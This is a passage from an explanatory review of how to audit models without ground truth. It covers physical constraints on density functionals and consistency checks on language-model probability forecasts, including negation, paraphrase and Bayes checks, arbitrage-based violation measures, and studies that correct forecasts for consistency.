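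The counts hide a loss, too. ωB97M-V fully meets the condition that exchange energy is negative, and COACH meets it only partly.

The agent searches also show that satisfying the conditions does not guarantee accuracy. Duston and colleagues used GPT-5.4 with all four checks to find a functional whose test error was 3.96 kcal/mol, compared with 3.64 for ωB97M-V. Its error on the validation data, which had guided the search, was much lower than ωB97M-V's, so it had overfitted despite the conditions. The best functional from Adhikari and colleagues reduced r2SCAN's average error in band gaps, an electronic property of solids, from 1.26 to 0.96 eV, but its predictions of atomic spacing were only about as good as PBE's.

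Most of this evidence fits Pederson and Burke's explanation. Conditions help where data are missing, but where data are plentiful, enforcing a strict pointwise version of them can exclude formulas that would have predicted well. Similarly, Kronberger and colleagues found that constraints in symbolic regression made formulas more sensible outside the data without improving test accuracy. A violation can therefore be serious for new materials even if the functional is excellent on every molecular benchmark.

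### Access, tolerance and proof

XCVerifier needs white-box access. A grid search does not, and works equally well on a network. A user who can see only the total E_xc for each density can't check the pointwise conditions at all, but can still check the exact ones. Pederson and Burke give a formula that separates correlation from the total:

E_c[n] = E_xc[n] − lim E_xc[n_γ]/γ as γ → ∞,

where n_γ is the same density squeezed by a factor of γ. In the true functional, exchange grows in proportion to γ and correlation grows more slowly, so dividing by γ leaves only exchange. By querying an unsqueezed and a strongly squeezed density, an auditor could estimate E_c and look for a positive value. Such a violation would be better evidence than one at a single point, because it wouldn't depend on how the developer wrote ε_xc.

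Whether a model needs a tolerance depends more on how it meets a condition than on whether it is a formula or a network. PBE's exchange formula and the constrained network both give exactly 1 for a uniform gas, apart from rounding. DM21 needs a tolerance for the conditions it learned from examples, and so does the agent's formula with the small extra factor.

Pederson and Burke found that SCAN meets the monotonicity condition on their grid, but fails it if one fitted constant rises from about 0.029 to more than 0.2. A proof that SCAN meets the condition would therefore apply only to its published constants. The wrapper around the constrained network enforces its three conditions for any weights, so they still hold after retraining. It does not enforce monotonicity, so to prove that condition an auditor would have to analyse the weights and repeat the analysis whenever they change.

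## Forecasts by language models: consistency checks without known answers

The functionals in the previous section take a few numbers as input, but a language model takes any text, so an auditor can't list its possible inputs or draw a random sample from all of them. The model may also answer the same question differently each time, and it is far too large for the solvers described earlier.

Forecasts are especially hard to check. If a model gives an event a 60% chance, nobody knows the outcome until later, and a single outcome doesn't reveal what the probability was. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) therefore compares a model's answers to related questions. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

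### Checks from the laws of probability

The simplest check uses an event A and its negation:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that a factory will close this year and 0.50 that it won't. The true probabilities add up to 1, so at least one forecast is off by at least 0.05. If each forecast is the price of a bet that pays 1 when the statement is true, a trader can sell both bets for 1.10. Exactly one statement will be true, so the trader pays out 1.00 and gains 0.10 whether or not the factory closes.

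Fluri and colleagues used four checks, each measuring the size of a violation on a scale from 0 to 1. They wrote or collected 380 questions, with 1,220 variants, and put them to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both current in 2023. The last two columns show how often the violation size was above 0.2.

| Check | Requirement | Violation size | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Distance of the sum from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
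| Paraphrase | Same forecast for every wording | Largest gap between two wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | For example, the number of people who have climbed Everest never falls | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation with the required order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) P(B) = P(B given A) P(A) | Square root of the gap between the two sides | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These rates are not comparable between checks. Because of the square root, a gap of 0.04 between the two sides of Bayes' rule has a violation size of 0.2, while the sum of a negation pair has to differ from 1 by 0.2 to reach the same size. The factory forecasts, whose sum differs from 1 by 0.1, would not count as a violation.

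Fluri and colleagues also tested a chess program that plays better than any human. Its evaluation of a position without pawns or castling should stay the same when the board is rotated. A genetic algorithm that altered positions to increase the difference between the two evaluations found up to nine times as many large violations as random sampling. This kind of search is harder with text, because a small change to a sentence can turn it into nonsense or a different question.

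### A trader's profit as a violation size

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to ten checks and measured each by the profit a trader could guarantee. In this version, prices move as the trader trades. Moving the price of a statement from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the statement turns out true and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if false.

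In the factory example, the trader's best move is to change the prices from 0.60 and 0.50 to about 0.5505 and 0.4495, which add up to 1. This earns about 0.01 whether or not the factory closes. In general, if the forecasts are p for A and q for not A, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If q = 1 − p, the expression in brackets is p + (1 − p) = 1, and the profit is zero.

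Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if V is at least 0.01, so the factory forecasts just fail. Forecasts of 0.99 and 0.04 also fail, although they add up to only 1.03. The first implies a 1% chance that the factory stays open, while the second implies a 4% chance, four times as high. The tolerance is therefore stricter near 0 and 1, which suits a user who cares about rare events.

A second measure compares each violation with the random error of an imaginary forecaster that simulates the future many times and reports how often the event occurs.

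### Consistency and accuracy in the 2024 tests

Paleka and colleagues took questions from prediction markets and had a language model write others from news articles. For each check, they combined these into 500 groups of related questions and asked every question separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of the market groups and 52% of the news groups.

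They then compared consistency with accuracy, measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's Brier score and its average guaranteed profit.

| Check | Market questions | News questions |
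|---|---|---|
| P(A) P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Same forecast for a reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Overall, less consistent forecasters were less accurate, but the negation check gave the opposite result on news questions. The comparison covered only a few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Even the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38).

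A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks, much as −sin(x) passes the sine identity. It fails the conditional check in the first row, which requires a forecast of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "A and B", because it answers 0.5. This may be one reason the conditional check was a better guide to accuracy.

### When a rewording changes the question

The paraphrase check is a form of the metamorphic testing described in the first section. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that labels sentences positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym should not change the label. But *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* points out that if the model gives a numerical score, changing "great" to "superb" may correctly raise the score.

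That study ran about 560,000 tests of 36 such relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests flagged a violation, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%. About 38% of the violations checked by hand were false alarms.

The most common cause of false alarms was changing the input too much or too little. One test was supposed to add a harmless spelling mistake but turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. The program marked "son" and "successor" as contradictory, although both correctly describe Charles II's relation to Charles I.

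Probability checks avoid the second problem because the answers are numbers. They can still go wrong if the questions aren't logically related in the way the check assumes. For instance, "Will Spain beat France?" and "Will France beat Spain?" are not negations of each other if the match can end in a draw.

Careful filtering seems to remove most such errors. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote groups of related questions, and a language model filtered out faulty ones. The filter rejected one of 1,581 negations and 35 of 404 partitions, which are lists of outcomes of which exactly one must occur. The researchers then reviewed 150 approved groups by hand, 50 of each of three types, and found no errors. With 95% confidence, the error rate for each type is at most 5.8%.

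### Separating random variation from contradiction

A model may give an event a probability of 0.60 today and 0.50 tomorrow by chance. Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the consistency violations above 0.2.

Repeating a failed test helps, but doesn't show that the test is valid, because a question whose meaning was changed by mistake will keep getting a different answer. In the metamorphic study, 62% of the tests that failed once failed in at least six of ten runs. Among the violations checked by hand, 21% of genuine faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of false alarms caused by a bad change to the input.

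Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated the two effects in seven current models by asking questions in three different wordings. The questions came with invented records, so Potash could calculate the true probabilities. In one example, a newspaper called the Gazette reports that a factory won't close, and the model has to judge from the records whether the Gazette is careful or careless. The correct probabilities satisfy

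P(close) = P(careful) P(close if careful) + P(careless) P(close if careless)

0.307 = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer, on the left, with the total calculated from its other answers. The gap between the two is measured in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%.

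If the gap is 0.3 in all three wordings, the model contradicts itself persistently. If it is 0.3, 0 and −0.3, the average is zero and the differences may be due to chance. Potash estimated the persistent gap from

(persistent gap)² = average of (mean gap)² − σ²/3,

where the mean gap is a question's average over the three wordings and σ² is the variance between wordings. Subtracting σ²/3 removes the random variation that remains after averaging three answers.

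| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The first column covers more questions than the others and uses a different kind of average, so it is best to compare models within a column. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's seems to come mostly from random variation. Averaging several answers would reduce that variation but would not remove Gemini's persistent gap. This contrast is tentative because the 95% intervals for the persistent gaps overlap (0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini and 0 to 0.25 for GLM).

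More reasoning did not make the models' answers more consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps and used the fewest reasoning tokens (the units of text a model produces while working out an answer). A model's answers were also no more consistent when it reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than another.

### Simple checks on real forecasts

The models in Potash's test easily passed the simplest checks. Their probabilities for a full set of alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. But the prompt contained all the evidence, which a real forecaster would have to find.

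Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real future events. They describe forecasting systems like this one as competitive with expert human forecasters. The probabilities it gave an event and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by about 0.22 (root-mean-square error). For sets of three or more mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, the error was about 0.47. The system researched each question separately, so it could base related forecasts on different evidence.

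Averaging ten runs of each question reduced the squared error by 76% for negations but only 21% for partitions. If the runs vary independently, averaging ten removes 90% of the squared error due to chance, so about 15% of the negation error and 76% of the partition error would remain however many runs were averaged. An auditor who tested only negations could wrongly conclude that averaging solves the problem.

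Asking each question once can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, in families of four similar questions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every repeat.

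These questions have known answers, so the test measures unreliability directly. It probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. Images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the results may have little bearing on written forecasts.

### Consistent errors

A model that gives 0.90 for an event and 0.10 for its negation passes the check even if the true probabilities are reversed. In the metamorphic study, GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three models, but in 21% of its tests the relation held even though the original answer was wrong.

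Violations can nevertheless help an auditor find unreliable answers. For every model Potash tested, questions with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The correlation is partly unavoidable, because two answers far apart can't both be close to the truth. Small gaps did not guarantee accuracy. Even when the gap was 0.1 or less, the models' average errors were between 0.21 and 0.41, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%.

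A large gap also doesn't show which answer to trust. When Gemini's gap was above 0.5, the total calculated from its separate answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku, this was true only 28% of the time.

### Does removing violations improve accuracy?

Early attempts to make forecasters more consistent had narrow effects. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together. The share of negation tests with a violation above 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrase tests and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule tests.

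Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with the prices their trader would choose, such as 0.5505 instead of 0.60 for the factory closing. This made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the checks they used for the correction, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks.

Yuan and colleagues explain why a correction can make a forecast worse. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so the second can't be more probable. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the correction moves the first forecast away from its true value.

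The correction still helps overall in this example, reducing the total squared error from 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 to 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025. In general, it never increases the total squared error, because the consistent forecasts form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two consistent sets of forecasts is also consistent. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to any point in it, and both the true probabilities and the actual outcomes are in the set. However, the guarantee covers the group of questions as a whole, so the forecast for the one question a user cares about may still get worse.

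Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. It reads a group of related questions together with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning. Its training score has three parts with about equal weight: the Brier score, a penalty for violations, and a penalty for moving far from the original forecasts. The Brier score uses only questions with known outcomes, but the violation penalty needs no labels, so it also applies to the generated questions.

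The table compares the full method with versions that each leave out one part, and with two simpler corrections. The changes are relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Sum-to-one violations | Ordering violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for violations | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
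| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten runs, no training | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest correction that removes all violations | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |

The clearest result is in the second row. Without the penalty for violations, the forecasts were much less consistent, but there was no detectable change in their accuracy. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on access to GPT-5.1's reasoning. Replacing the related questions with repeated runs also made no significant difference to accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that contradictions between questions helped the model correct its forecasts.

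Yuan and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same three types of relation: negations, partitions and ordered events. The earlier experiments showed that fixing one kind of violation can leave others unchanged or make them worse, so an auditor of the revised forecasts should include other checks, such as those on conditional probabilities.
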